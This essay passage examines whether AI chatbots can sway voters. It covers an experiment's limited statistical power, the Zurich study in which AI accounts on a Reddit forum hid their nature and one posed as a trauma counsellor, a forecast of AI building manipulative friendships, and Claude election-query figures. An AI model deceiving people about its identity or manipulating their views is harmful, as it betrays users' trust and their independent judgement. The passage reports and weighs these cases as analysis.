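Defenders of the original argument can reply that nobody would notice an effect of a realistic size. Even the experiment by Velez and colleagues couldn't measure such an effect precisely. It estimated a 1-point change in the hypothetical vote, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Detecting a true 1-point effect 80% of the time would take about 37,000 people, but only 2,566 completed the final survey. An ordinary election has no control group, so a chatbot could change a close result without leaving clear evidence.

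AI has also persuaded people outside a survey in at least one case. In an earlier article, Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the human users did. They also lied about their identities, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, since real manipulators will lie too. But the forum's members had already agreed to listen, so the result supports the view that attention is the main obstacle.

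Linch accepts that AI persuasion has had little effect on the world so far, but argues that it could surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. A skilled human manipulator may build a friendship over years or start a movement. If AI learned to do this, its past failures to persuade people by text message would be a poor guide to what it could achieve. This is a forecast, however, and today's experiments can neither confirm nor refute it.

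The more immediate change may be in how often people themselves raise politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. Users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about one in 10,000 conversations. Campaigns have to pay to get voters' attention, but Claude already had the attention of the people who asked it how to vote.
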